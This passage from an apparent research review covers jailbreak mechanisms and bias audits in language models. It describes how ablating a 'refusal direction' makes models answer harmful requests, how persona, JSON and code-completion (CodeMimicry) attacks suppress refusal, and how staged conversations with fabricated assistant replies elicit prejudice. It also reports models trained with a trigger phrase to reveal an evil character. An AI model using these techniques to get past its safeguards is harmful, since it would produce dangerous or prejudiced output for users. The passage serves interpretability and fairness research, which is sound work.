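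PAIR is the closest of these methods to a roleplay prompt, but it uses other techniques too, so its failure doesn't establish that personas no longer work. The evidence on code is a little older. CodeMimicry usually succeeded on the newest models Liang and colleagues tested, but those models date from 2025. Developers have since released more capable ones, and these experiments don't show whether a simple persona or an unfinished function would still get past them. A fair test would have to include newly written prompts, because a model may refuse a well-known prompt like DAN and still comply when asked to play a new character, such as an innkeeper.

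## Measurements inside the model: what happens to refusal

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers whether it failed to detect the harm in a request or detected it and complied anyway. With open models, whose parameters anyone can download, they can look for the difference in the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Each layer of the model in turn adds its output to the activation, using information from that token and earlier ones, and the model uses the final list to predict the next token. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so subtracting one activation from another gives a direction in that space. Many researchers think models represent concepts as such directions.

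Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens that follow the instruction and mark the end of the user's turn. For each layer and token position, they averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

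r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

This produced many candidate directions. The team tried them on further instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else. The projection of a new prompt's activation x onto the direction measures how strongly the prompt expresses it:

score(x) = (x · r) / |r|.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 3), which has length 5. If the direct question about Arden and Brill has the activation (6, 2), its score is (6 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 6. If the question to the innkeeper has the activation (2, −1), its score is (2 × 4 − 1 × 3) / 5 = 1. The harmful average scores 5.2 and the harmless average 0.2, so the innkeeper version scores much closer to the harmless average.

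To test whether the direction causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations while the model was running. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂, where r̂ = r / |r|.

In the example, r̂ is (0.8, 0.6), and the direct question's activation changes from (6, 2) to (1.2, −1.6), which has a score of zero. Adding r to the harmless average (1, −1) turns it into the harmful average (5, 2).

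The direction affects refusal and isn't merely correlated with it. Removing it at every layer and token made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The refusal direction doesn't explain all resistance, however. When Arditi and colleagues permanently removed it from Llama 2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a set of HarmBench requests without its standard opening instructions, which include safety guidelines, but to only 22.6% with them. For Qwen 7B, the opening instructions made little difference. They also caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might represent something like harm or danger.

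"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines one jailbreak in detail, an optimised suffix used on Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced the refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. The components that normally contribute most to the signal shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. This explains clearly how a jailbreak can work, but it covers only one suffix and one small model.

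### More than one direction

Later work has found that more than one direction can control refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in several languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole families of directions can do so, forming cones in the space of activations.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals were more like one another than like the rest. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect: the model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. The paper's explanation is that all the kinds share a core of features that produce refusal,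 and each kind also has its own features that affect its style.

Arditi and colleagues' direction is thus still a good way to control refusal, but a less reliable way to detect it, because a prompt could score low on one direction while another still carried a refusal signal.

### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether a correction for one type of jailbreak also stops others. They combined 352 harmful requests with 25 types of jailbreak and ran them on four open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well enough, they took the activation for a request with the jailbreak, subtracted the activation for the same request without it, and averaged the differences to get what they call a jailbreak vector.

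The vectors for different jailbreak types pointed in broadly similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The team then subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model processed previously successful jailbreaks of every type. Whichever vector they used, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14%, and often to zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it only to between 57% and 71%.

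The effect held across roleplay and format attacks. With the vector from a prompt that casts the model as the user's evil confidant, 0% to 11% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model. With the vector from a prompt that asks for an answer in JSON, 0% to 7% did. Adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests also produced jailbreaks 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

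Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component. Subtracting any jailbreak vector may instead simply push the model towards refusing, much as adding the refusal direction does. The transfer test can't rule this out because it used only harmful requests. Even if the jailbreaks do share a component, it may come late. A persona and a JSON template could affect different earlier steps and still both end up weakening the same refusal signal.

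### Code prompts in Llama 3

Liang and colleagues examined activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to find out why their code attack, CodeMimicry, works on some requests and fails on others. They collected 50 attack prompts that had succeeded, 50 that the model had refused, and 50 harmless code prompts that another model wrote from ordinary instructions. For each prompt, they recorded the last token's activation at every layer.

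In the early layers, the three sets overlapped. From layer 16 onwards, the refused prompts formed a separate group, while the successful ones stayed mixed with the harmless ones. To measure this, the team defined their own refusal direction as

v = (μ_refused − μ_harmless) / |μ_refused − μ_harmless|,

where both averages come from code prompts. The refused prompts must score higher than the harmless ones on average, because that difference defines the direction. The informative result concerns the successful prompts, which the team didn't use to define it. They scored close to the harmless prompts in all the layers examined.

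This is good evidence that successful code attacks fail to set off the usual refusal signal. It is much weaker evidence that the code format is responsible, because the 50 refused prompts were also unfinished programs and evidently still produced the signal. Some other feature must separate the two groups, perhaps how openly the program's comments state its purpose. There is some evidence that format matters for another restricted kind of answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that refusal weakens when a model has to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter.

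Liang and colleagues also changed the model's activations, using a vector equal to the difference between the average activations for refused and successful prompts. Their formula makes this vector point towards refusal, and the results suggest the same, although they describe it as pointing towards success. As they added more of it, the model refused more of the prompts that had previously worked, with the strongest effect near layer 16. In a companion test, steering got the model to complete harmful programs that it had previously refused.

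Larger models might process code differently from Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, so the team repeated both tests on Llama-3.1-70B, with 27 refused prompts instead of 50. Successful prompts again scored close to harmless ones, and steering worked best near layer 40. Arditi and colleagues likewise found a refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Within this range, greater size alone doesn't remove the pattern.

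Commercial models may still differ, as they did in Pan and colleagues' test of JSON tool descriptions. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models, so they can't check whether the pattern found in Llama also appears in them. The Llama results show one way a code prompt can get past refusal, but not how common it is in the leading models of 2026.

### Directions for personas

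Researchers have applied the same arithmetic to character traits. Lambert describes persona vectors, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2025. The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and takes the difference between the model's average activations when it shows that trait and when it doesn't. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it. Developers can also monitor a model by projecting its activations onto the vector.

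*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study with several Anthropic authors, extended this from single traits to whole characters. The researchers had three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that were sufficiently in character.

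The roles differed mainly along a scale from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to professional ones, such as a consultant or an evaluator. The models' ordinary assistant character was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant direction as the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average for all the fully played roles.

They then tested 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question from Shah and colleagues' collection. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant greatly reduced the harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the models usually answered the question harmlessly instead. For instance, when Llama 3.3 70B played an author who favours the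 subjugation of women, it proposed limiting women's part in politics. After the push, it suggested education and training for women.

The assistant direction therefore seems to have a different effect from the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues' preliminary tests support this, since removing the refusal direction didn't appear to change a model's personality apart from its refusals. So a persona may change what a model says as well as how likely it is to answer.

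Distance from the assistant doesn't by itself make a model harmful. In another test, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role in the first turn of a conversation and asked a harmful question in the second. The model's position along the assistant direction in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second (0.39 to 0.52), accounting for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

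The direction also appears to predate safety training. When Lu and colleagues added it to two base models, the models more often completed sentences about themselves in the voice of helpful people such as therapists and consultants. This fits Marks and colleagues' account of the assistant as one of the base model's characters, though it doesn't show that a model literally weighs up characters.

To keep a model near its assistant character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the projection and corrected any activation h that fell below it:

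h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the assistant direction. If v has length 1, the minimum is 3 and the projection is 1, the formula adds 2 units in the assistant's direction; if the projection is already above 3, it adds nothing. In the two models where they report results, this reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The change in character thus seems to cause a large part of the harm, but many persona prompts still worked after the correction.

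Code-format jailbreaks probably work differently from roleplay. In simulated conversations, requests for programming help kept the models close to the assistant persona, while requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it. These conversations were not attacks, but they give little reason to think that a request to complete a program succeeds by changing the model's persona.

### Trained character and matching prompts

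A persona can have a much greater effect on a model that has already learned a similar character. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to everyday questions about subjects such as health, given by a character that was evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. Before and after this training, they sent the models 100 malicious requests framed to suit the character, and counted an answer only if it gave usable help.

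With the same prompts, the success rate rose from 0% or 1% before training to between 45% and 81% afterwards, so the training must have caused the increase. In another version, the team trained the models to show the bad character only when a trigger phrase appeared. Without the trigger, these models refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests. With the trigger and a matching prompt, they gave usable harmful help in 44% to 95% of cases. A model can therefore pass an ordinary refusal test and still have a learned disposition that the right prompt brings out.

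Su and colleagues also projected the activations of the evil model's answers onto a persona vector for evil. Successful jailbreaks with matching prompts scored high, while direct malicious requests that failed stayed near the baseline. But the team averaged the activations over the answers, and an answer that helps with a crime contains more malicious text than one that doesn't. The high scores may therefore partly reflect what the model wrote rather than what caused it to write that. Su and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Their results also concern models deliberately trained to have a bad character, and the same prompts had almost no effect on the models before that training.

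### Missing the harm, or recognising it and complying

A jailbreak can get past refusal in two ways. It can keep the model's activations from distinguishing a harmful request from harmless ones, or it can leave that distinction intact and still get the model to comply.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell these routes apart in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Refusal depended heavily on the formatting tokens. Without them, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

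The model answered some harmful requests even without a jailbreak. At the end of the instruction, its activations for these requests mostly resembled those for harmful requests it had refused. At the end of the formatting tokens, they resembled those for harmless requests it had answered. The model apparently represented these requests as harmful but did not refuse them.

A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers gave the model a harmless request, then asked it whether the request could cause harm, so the right answer was no. The model tended to say yes when they pushed its activations along the harmfulness direction, but still said no when they pushed them along the refusal direction. If both directions represented the same thing, the two changes should have had the same effect.

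Zhao and colleagues tested three types of jailbreak: optimised suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. They report that some weakened refusal without fully reversing the model's internal classification of the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) proposes a possible reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal differ most in the late layers, so a prompt might suppress one and leave the other active. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about certain jailbreaks, not all of them.

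Ball and colleagues' results seem to support the first route more. In most of their models, successful jailbreaks reduced a measure of perceived harmfulness. The largest falls came from prompts that surround the request with harmless writing tasks, such as poems on other subjects, but these weren't the most successful jailbreaks. On Qwen 14B, the evil-confidant persona reduced perceived harmfulness less, yet it worked on 96.88% of requests, which fits a model recognizing that a request is harmful and then complying. The JSON prompts also worked well on most of the models, but Ball and colleagues don't single them out for an unusually large or small fall in perceived harmfulness.

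Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness at the marker that ends the instruction, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model mainly represents refusal there. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the instruction's tokens instead, the measured falls in harmfulness were smaller in three of the four models. Part of what looked like a failure to recognise harm may therefore have been a weaker tendency to refuse.

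The same problem affects the CodeMimicry results. Liang and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 failed to recognise the malicious purpose of the programs it completed. But they measured only the last token, using a direction that separates prompts the model refused from harmless ones. A model that recognised the harm but didn't refuse could produce the same scores. Disguised requests are still the most plausible cases of the first route, because Ren and colleagues' attack on GPT-4 worked better when the request was harder to read. The internal measurements don't yet confirm that explanation.

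These experiments mostly used requests for help with crime or violence, so they don't directly support either route for prejudice. Zhao and colleagues found that the direction for harmfulness varies with the category of risk, while refusal directions vary less. The harmfulness direction for dangerous recipes may therefore be a poor guide to how a model represents a request to rank Arden and Brill by honesty.

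## Bias audits that use personas, staged conversations and code

A bias audit sends a model many prompts about groups of people and counts the prejudiced outputs. Some audits use the same personas and unfinished programs as jailbreaks. Depending on the audit, the outputs counted are insults, wrong answers in an exam, any ranking of two groups, or any line of code that depends on race. What an audit can reveal about learned associations depends on what it counts and how much of the prejudice was already in its prompts.

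### Which groups a persona insults

For *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues collected more than 500,000 outputs from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave it 90 personas: 69 well-known figures such as politicians and journalists, 12 people with common names, and nine bare descriptions such as "a good person". For most of the analysis, they asked each persona to say something bad about more than 100 subjects, including races, religions, countries and professions. An automatic scorer rated each answer's toxicity (roughly, how rude or hateful it was) from 0 to 1, and the team used the highest score from five attempts.

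The model's average toxicity score was 0.11 without a persona, 0.06 as "a good person", 0.14 as "a normal person" and 0.64 as "a terrible person". Among real figures, dictators averaged 0.40 and businesspeople 0.15. The team also asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be bad, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the toxicity of the answers. As the persona account predicts, toxicity therefore depended on the character as well as the instruction to play one.

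Some of the hostility came from the team's requests for negative statements. Average toxicity was 0.28 when they asked personas to say something bad about a subject, and 0.17 when they asked them to say something about it. But more than 8% of the answers to the neutral request still scored above 0.5, so a user who assigns a persona can get a toxic answer without asking for one.

Average toxicity across the personas also varied with the group being described, from 0.10 for Africans to 0.29 for Northern Europeans, and was higher for men than for women. Deshpande and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual pattern of abuse online. If a persona only reproduced what the training documents contained, the groups that people insult most online should have received the most insults here too.

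### Biases attributed to safety training

Deshpande and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from training on human feedback, which may have covered some groups better than others. The model might soften or refuse insults to the better-covered groups, even when it plays a dictator. A low score for a group would then reflect this training, and the model could still have many negative associations with the group. This is a hypothesis, because the team did not test a version of the model without that training.

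*BiasJailbreak* (Lee and Seong, 2024) also blames safety training for differences in how models treat groups. Lee and Seong sent nine models harmful requests presented as fiction, in which the user claimed to belong to a particular group, varying only the name of the group. Each model had supplied the names, in pairs of privileged and marginalised groups such as "wealthy" and "impoverished".

All nine models complied more often when the user claimed to belong to a marginalised group than when the user claimed to belong to a privileged one. GPT-4o complied with 54.7% of requests from users who claimed a marginalised identity, compared with 41.9% for privileged groups and 46.0% when the user named no group. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 33.7%, 27.6% and 31.0%. The gap between marginalised and privileged groups ranged from 3.0 percentage points for Qwen2 to 12.8 for GPT-4o.

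The group in these figures is the one the user claims to belong to, not the target of the harmful request. The figures show that a stated identity can affect whether a model refuses, but not what the model would write about that group. The size of the gap also depends on the requests used. On Llama 2, it was 8.8 points with requests from JailbreakBench and 2.8 with requests from AdvBench. Lee and Seong describe judging success by the absence of stock refusal phrases, so some counted successes may have been harmless stories.

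Lee and Seong call the effect a safety-induced bias, but they concede that such biases can also come from the original training documents or a model's standing instructions, and that their origin is hard to pinpoint. A model must be trained to refuse, but the link between a kind of user and a kind of request could have formed before that training. Comparing models before and after safety training could separate these explanations, but neither team made that comparison.

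### Personas that sit exams

An audit can also test for prejudice without asking a model for its opinion of anyone. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and had the models answer questions from 24 test sets on subjects including mathematics, law, physics, history and programming. A person's religion doesn't affect the right answer to a chemistry question, so any drop in accuracy would have to come from what the model assumed about the persona.

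GPT-3.5 Turbo scored on average 33% lower when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 test sets. When answering as a religious person, it scored at least 35% lower than when answering as "a human". It showed no significant overall drop when answering as a man, a woman or a white person. When asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the model answered no.

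The model often declined to answer and gave the persona's identity as the reason. In one case, it said that a physically disabled person could not do the calculations. Such replies made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's, but less than 11% of errors for personas defined by race, gender or politics. Scores also differed between personas on questions the model tried to answer. On one set of university mathematics questions, the model scored 39% lower as a supporter of Donald Trump than as a supporter of Barack Obama. This was an especially large gap among many comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated it.

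These results are better evidence of a learned association than an insult the model was asked to produce. The prompts may have led the model to vary its performance by persona, since one of the three instructions was to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities and another was to act in strict accordance with the identity. But "a human" performed no differently from no persona at all, so taking on a role did not by itself lower the scores. Nothing in the prompts said that disabled people know less history, either, so the direction of the difference had to come from the model.

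Gupta and colleagues don't know whether the association behind the refusals came from the first stage of training or from later training. A model that has learned to be cautious about disability might refuse to do sums as a result. The effect also depended on how the instructions were worded. With one of the three instructions, the disabled persona's average drop rose from 40% to 53%.

Their broadest claim is weaker than these results. They count a persona as showing bias if its accuracy fell significantly on at least one of the 24 test sets, which was true of 80% of personas for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80% for Llama 2 70B and 42% for GPT-4 Turbo. A persona could easily meet this criterion by chance. If chance alone produced a significant drop 2.5% of the time and the tests were independent, about 45% of personas would show at least one drop (1 − 0.975²⁴). A stricter comparison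 of the scores would make accidental drops rarer, so this calculation doesn't show that the GPT-4 Turbo result was due to chance. But significant drops on 23 of the 24 test sets are much stronger evidence of bias than a drop on one.

Simple instructions did little to correct the problem in tests. The team told GPT-3.5 Turbo not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as equal in competence to any other human. The last instruction widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Giving the persona relevant expertise helped, for example by making it a physically disabled historian for the history questions. Simply calling the persona an expert worked less well, but adding specific expertise is possible only when the developer knows the subject in advance.

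### Questions that call for a ranking

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing*, ran a larger test of the effect of roles. In the 2026 version of their paper, GPT-4o wrote 550 roles and 60 questions for each, for a total of 33,000 questions. The team asked ten models almost all of these questions three times each, and counted a model's response to a question as biased if at least two of its three answers were biased.

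The models gave 107,580 biased answers, about 33% of the total. When the team repeated the questions without the roles, every model gave fewer biased answers, with an average reduction of 23.8%. The overall rate was still about 25%, so roles increased bias, but most of the biased answers didn't depend on a role. The roles were also far from typical, because the team had asked GPT-4o for groups that might be especially likely to discriminate against others.

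The form of the question affected bias more than the role did. When assigned roles, the models gave biased answers to about 6% of yes-or-no questions, 42% of questions offering a choice between groups, and 50% of questions asking why one group was better than another. A "why" question presupposes the difference it asks the model to explain, which partly accounts for the high rate. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, since simple rules classified answers to the other two kinds of question, while GPT-4o mini judged the "why" answers. Its verdicts matched human labels 80.7% of the time, and it was also one of the ten models tested.

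For the choice questions, only declining to choose counted as unbiased. In one, the team asked whether Asian or European architects produced more functional designs. Both GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B declined until the team told them to answer as an architect. GPT-4o mini then chose the Asian architects, and Llama 3 70B chose the European ones.

This scoring measures whether a model will rank groups. In the running example, the innkeeper would count as biased whether he called Arden or Brill more honest, even if he picked a town at random each time. That is reasonable for an audit of behaviour, because users may take offence at either answer. But it doesn't measure learned associations, which should favour the same group repeatedly.

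### Staged conversations

Some audits fabricate a reply in which the model expresses a prejudice. A program that sends messages to a chatbot usually sends the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies, so whoever controls the program can add replies that the model never gave. *CoBia* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner, 2025) used this method to test whether a model would reject a prejudice that it appeared to have already expressed.

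In the running example, the conversation would show the assistant calling people from Brill dishonest, and the user would then ask it to explain why. The team took 2,841 pairings of a group and a negative trait, covering 112 groups, from three collections of stereotypes. They tested 11 models with the conversation both as a chat history and as a single message. For comparison, they asked about the same groups and traits in three other ways: directly, with the model playing a persona that has no rules, and with the model playing a cultural sociologist who studies stereotypes.

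The table shows the percentage of answers judged biased for three of the models. The main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, checked answers for derogatory or stereotypical statements and for agreement with the prejudice. A second set of judging instructions focused on whether the answer agreed with the specific claim about the specific group.

| Model | Judge | Direct question | Expert role | No-rules persona | Staged conversation |
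|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Main | 19.6 | 2.4 | 42.1 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Second | 24.8 | 19.6 | 30.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Main | 17.5 | 4.9 | 16.6 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Second | 31.1 | 21.0 | 28.8 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Main | 2.3 | 2.9 | 64.9 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Second | 1.9 | 1.1 | 21.3 | 29.0 |

The figures for staged conversations favor the attack because they count a success if either form of the conversation worked. On Llama 3.3 70B, the chat history alone succeeded 77.1% of the time and the single message 72.5%, according to the main judge, and both rates are still far above those of the other methods. The judge was also grading its own answers, but staged conversations also led on this model under the second set of instructions and a separate safety classifier.

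No-rules personas had much less consistent effects. On GPT-4o mini, the persona elicited no more bias than the direct question by either standard. On Gemma 2 27B, it was the most effective method according to the main judge but not the second. Nikeghbal and colleagues examined the answers on which the judges disagreed and found that many were offensive without being biased against the group in the question. For example, an innkeeper who swears at a guest for asking a stupid question about Brill is being abusive without saying anything about whether people from Brill are honest.

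Four people labelled a sample of the outputs. Where the two sets of instructions led to different verdicts on a no-rules persona, the verdict from the second set matched the human majority 83% of the time. Much of the apparent prejudice from these personas was therefore probably just bad language. This weakens any audit that relies on a toxicity score, including Deshpande and colleagues' study, because the score can count an insult to the user as hostility towards a group. On GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B, however, the flagged answers from no-rules personas were directed at the groups.

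Polite answers can cause the opposite problem. With the sociologist role, the share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers counted as biased fell from 19.6% to 2.4% under the main judge's standard, but only from 24.8% to 19.6% under the second standard. A sociologist might explain a stereotype by pointing to poverty or past injustice, and the second standard counts such an answer as agreement if it accepts that the stereotype has some basis in fact. The standards differ here on whether explaining a prejudice supports it. That is partly a disagreement about what bias is, so more accurate judging alone wouldn't settle it.

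Nikeghbal and colleagues conclude that staged conversations reveal deeply embedded biases. Their results clearly show that models often fail to reject a prejudice that appears in their own earlier replies. But the researchers chose the group and the trait, and their final question asked the model to explain the claim, not to judge whether it was true. A model with no prior view of Brill might explain its people's dishonesty just to stay consistent with the conversation. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish a learned association from a tendency to go along with the earlier conversation.

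Models accepted prejudices about national origin most often and resisted those about race, religion and sexual orientation more. The staging was the same for every kind of group, but the stereotypes came from different collections. One collection supplied 204 of the 228 national-origin pairings, while another supplied 1,820 of the 1,824 gender pairings. The differences may have arisen because some categories contained milder traits that were easier to accept. To rule this out, the team would have had to pair the same traits with groups of every kind.

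### Functions with a race or gender field

In December 2022, Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, got ChatGPT to write a function that judged scientists by race and gender. According to The Story Exchange, a news site, the code accepted only white men. Piantadosi saw this as a sign of a fundamental problem with how such models work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, advised him to press the "thumbs down" button, which reports a bad response.

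The example spread widely, but it is one output from one request. The request also made race and gender the basis for the decision, which explains why the answer depended on them. It doesn't explain why the function chose white men, a choice that matches a familiar stereotype about scientists.

*Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, a 2023 study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, makes it possible to test the objection. They gave models the first line of a function meant to find people with some quality, such as being lazy or stylish. The function took a field such as ethnicity, religion or gender as input. They collected ten completions for each of 392 such prompts. The models were Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and several sizes of two other code models, InCoder and CodeGen. A trained classifier counted a completion as biased if the code singled out a group for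 the quality.

The table compares ten negative adjectives with ten positive ones, all chosen at random. The last column gives the share of ordinary programming problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Biased with negative adjectives (%) | Biased with positive adjectives (%) | Programming problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder 1.3B | 22.9 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| CodeGen 350M | 10.0 | 9.5 | 12.8 |
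| InCoder 6.7B | 32.0 | 34.4 | 15.2 |
| CodeGen 2.7B | 49.1 | 49.5 | 23.7 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 58.6 | 63.6 | 26.1 |
| Codex | 81.9 | 82.4 | 47.0 |

These scores seem to measure mainly how reliably a model fills in the field it has been given. Each prompt began with two harmless finished functions that selected cars or apples by comparing a field with a fixed value, and a good code model continues the pattern by comparing ethnicity with a fixed value. As the objection predicts, models that were better at programming had higher scores, with one exception, and negative adjectives produced about as much biased code as positive ones in every model. If the scores measured hostility, one would expect negative adjectives to produce more.

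The choice of group is more informative. For pairs of groups, Liu and colleagues calculated

unfairness = (f₁ − f₂) / max(f₁, f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of the biased completions that single out each group. If 40 completions single out men and 30 single out women, the score is (40 − 30) / 40 = 0.25. A score of zero means that the model chose both equally often, and a negative score means that it chose the second group more often.

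InCoder 6.7B's bias between white and Black people changed direction depending on the adjectives used. With one set of negative adjectives, the model singled out Black people more often (a score of −0.24), and with another it singled out white people more often (0.66). A stable prejudice about one of these groups should not reverse when the adjectives change, unless the particular words matter.

The results for gender were more consistent. The same model named men more often than women with both sets of negative adjectives (0.65 and 0.68) and with positive ones (0.57). It seems to have learned to treat men as the default example of a person, whatever quality the function is meant to check, which is a different bias from a negative view of men. The direction reversed with comparative words such as "better" and "worse", though there were only two words of each kind.

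Codex, InCoder and CodeGen were code-completion models, not chatbots with safety training, so these experiments involved no jailbreak. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested five models that follow instructions in ordinary language, including GPT-4. They asked for functions to carry out 334 tasks, such as assessing job candidates, estimating incomes or setting insurance fees. Each prompt listed details that the function might use, including age, race and gender, but let the model choose which to use. They removed prompts that openly asked for a biased decision.

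Their test for bias was exact. They ran each function with two values of a protected attribute and kept everything else the same. The function was biased if the results differed:

f(other details, v₁) ≠ f(other details, v₂).

In the running example, the function that returns 0.8 for Arden and 0.6 for Brill fails this test, and so does one that swaps the scores. By this standard, between 13.47% and 49.10% of the functions were biased on gender, depending on the model. For GPT-4 Turbo, 52.10% were biased on age. When the team ran each task five times, at least one function was biased on age for 84.13% of the tasks.

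Listing the protected attributes in these prompts still encouraged the models to use them. But the models didn't have to, and the large differences between them show that the prompts alone didn't determine the result. The team also showed GPT-4 the results of its failed tests and asked it to correct the code. With the most effective prompt, the share of functions with any bias fell from 59.88% to 4.79%. GPT-4 could therefore do most of the tasks without making the result depend on a protected attribute.

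Even so, the test doesn't distinguish prejudice from other reasons to use an attribute. Huang and colleagues counted education, occupation and region as protected, along with race and gender. A function that requires a medical degree for a job as a doctor would fail, as would one that charges older people more for health insurance. Their rates for gender or race are closer to evidence of prejudice than their overall rates. Rates that showed which group was favoured would be closer still, because a model that sometimes favours men and sometimes women would have the same score on this test as one that always favours men.

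The objection about the field is therefore largely right about the number of biased functions, but less convincing about which groups they favour. A researcher could test it by replacing the race field with "town of birth", with Arden and Brill as possible values. If the model used the towns just as often, the field alone could explain how often it used race. If it also favoured each town about half the time, but favoured white people in nearly every run with race, the preference for white people would still need another explanation.

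### An invented group as a control

Adding an invented group for comparison can improve audits that use personas or conversations. A model has read nothing about the people of an invented town, so researchers can use what it writes about them to estimate the effect of the prompt itself. They can then check whether the model treats a real group worse than the invented one.

Suppose the innkeeper compares the honesty of two groups, and the prompt names a real group first and an invented town second. In 200 runs, he rates the real group lower 140 times, or 70%. The researcher then replaces the real group with another invented town and changes nothing else. In 200 new runs, the innkeeper rates the first town lower 110 times, or 55%.

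Without the control, the researcher might compare 70% with the 50% expected from a coin toss and report an excess of 20 percentage points. The control suggests that whichever group comes first may be at a slight disadvantage, so the better estimate is 70 − 55 = 15 points. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.048.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 9 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 24 points. The prompt alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. With the same percentages but only 50 runs of each version, the margin would be about 19 points, and the researcher couldn't rule out a difference of zero.

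The researcher should use several invented names, because a name's sound may affect the model's answers. Brill, for instance, resembles "brilliant", which might help its people in a comparison of intelligence. The researcher should also swap the order of the groups and ask both which group is more honest and which is less honest. Including several real groups would help too, since a model might be more willing to judge groups it has read about.

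A control for Nikeghbal and colleagues' staged conversation would make the assistant appear to have attributed the same negative trait to an invented people. If the model explained the trait as readily for them as for a real nationality, the staged conversation would account for most of the result. The same kind of control for Gupta and colleagues' study would have the model take the exams as a person from Brill. If accuracy fell about as much as it did with the religious persona, that would suggest that naming any particular background lowers the score.

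An excess for the real group could still have more than one explanation. The model may associate the group with dishonesty whoever is speaking, or it may have learned that opinionated innkeepers tend to say such things about that group. Both associations come from training, but only the first is likely to affect an ordinary answer. Repeating the comparison with other speakers would help distinguish them.

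## Whether the bias was in the model before the attack

When a jailbreak produces a prejudiced answer, the attack may have exposed an association the model had already learned (the uncovering reading), or the model may have made up the prejudice to suit the prompt (the invention reading). The table gives the predictions of each reading for a model that, playing the innkeeper, has called people from Brill less honest than people from Arden.

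| Where a researcher looks | Uncovering reading | Invention reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts | Activations for a plain mention of Brill already predict the low rating | They don't predict it |
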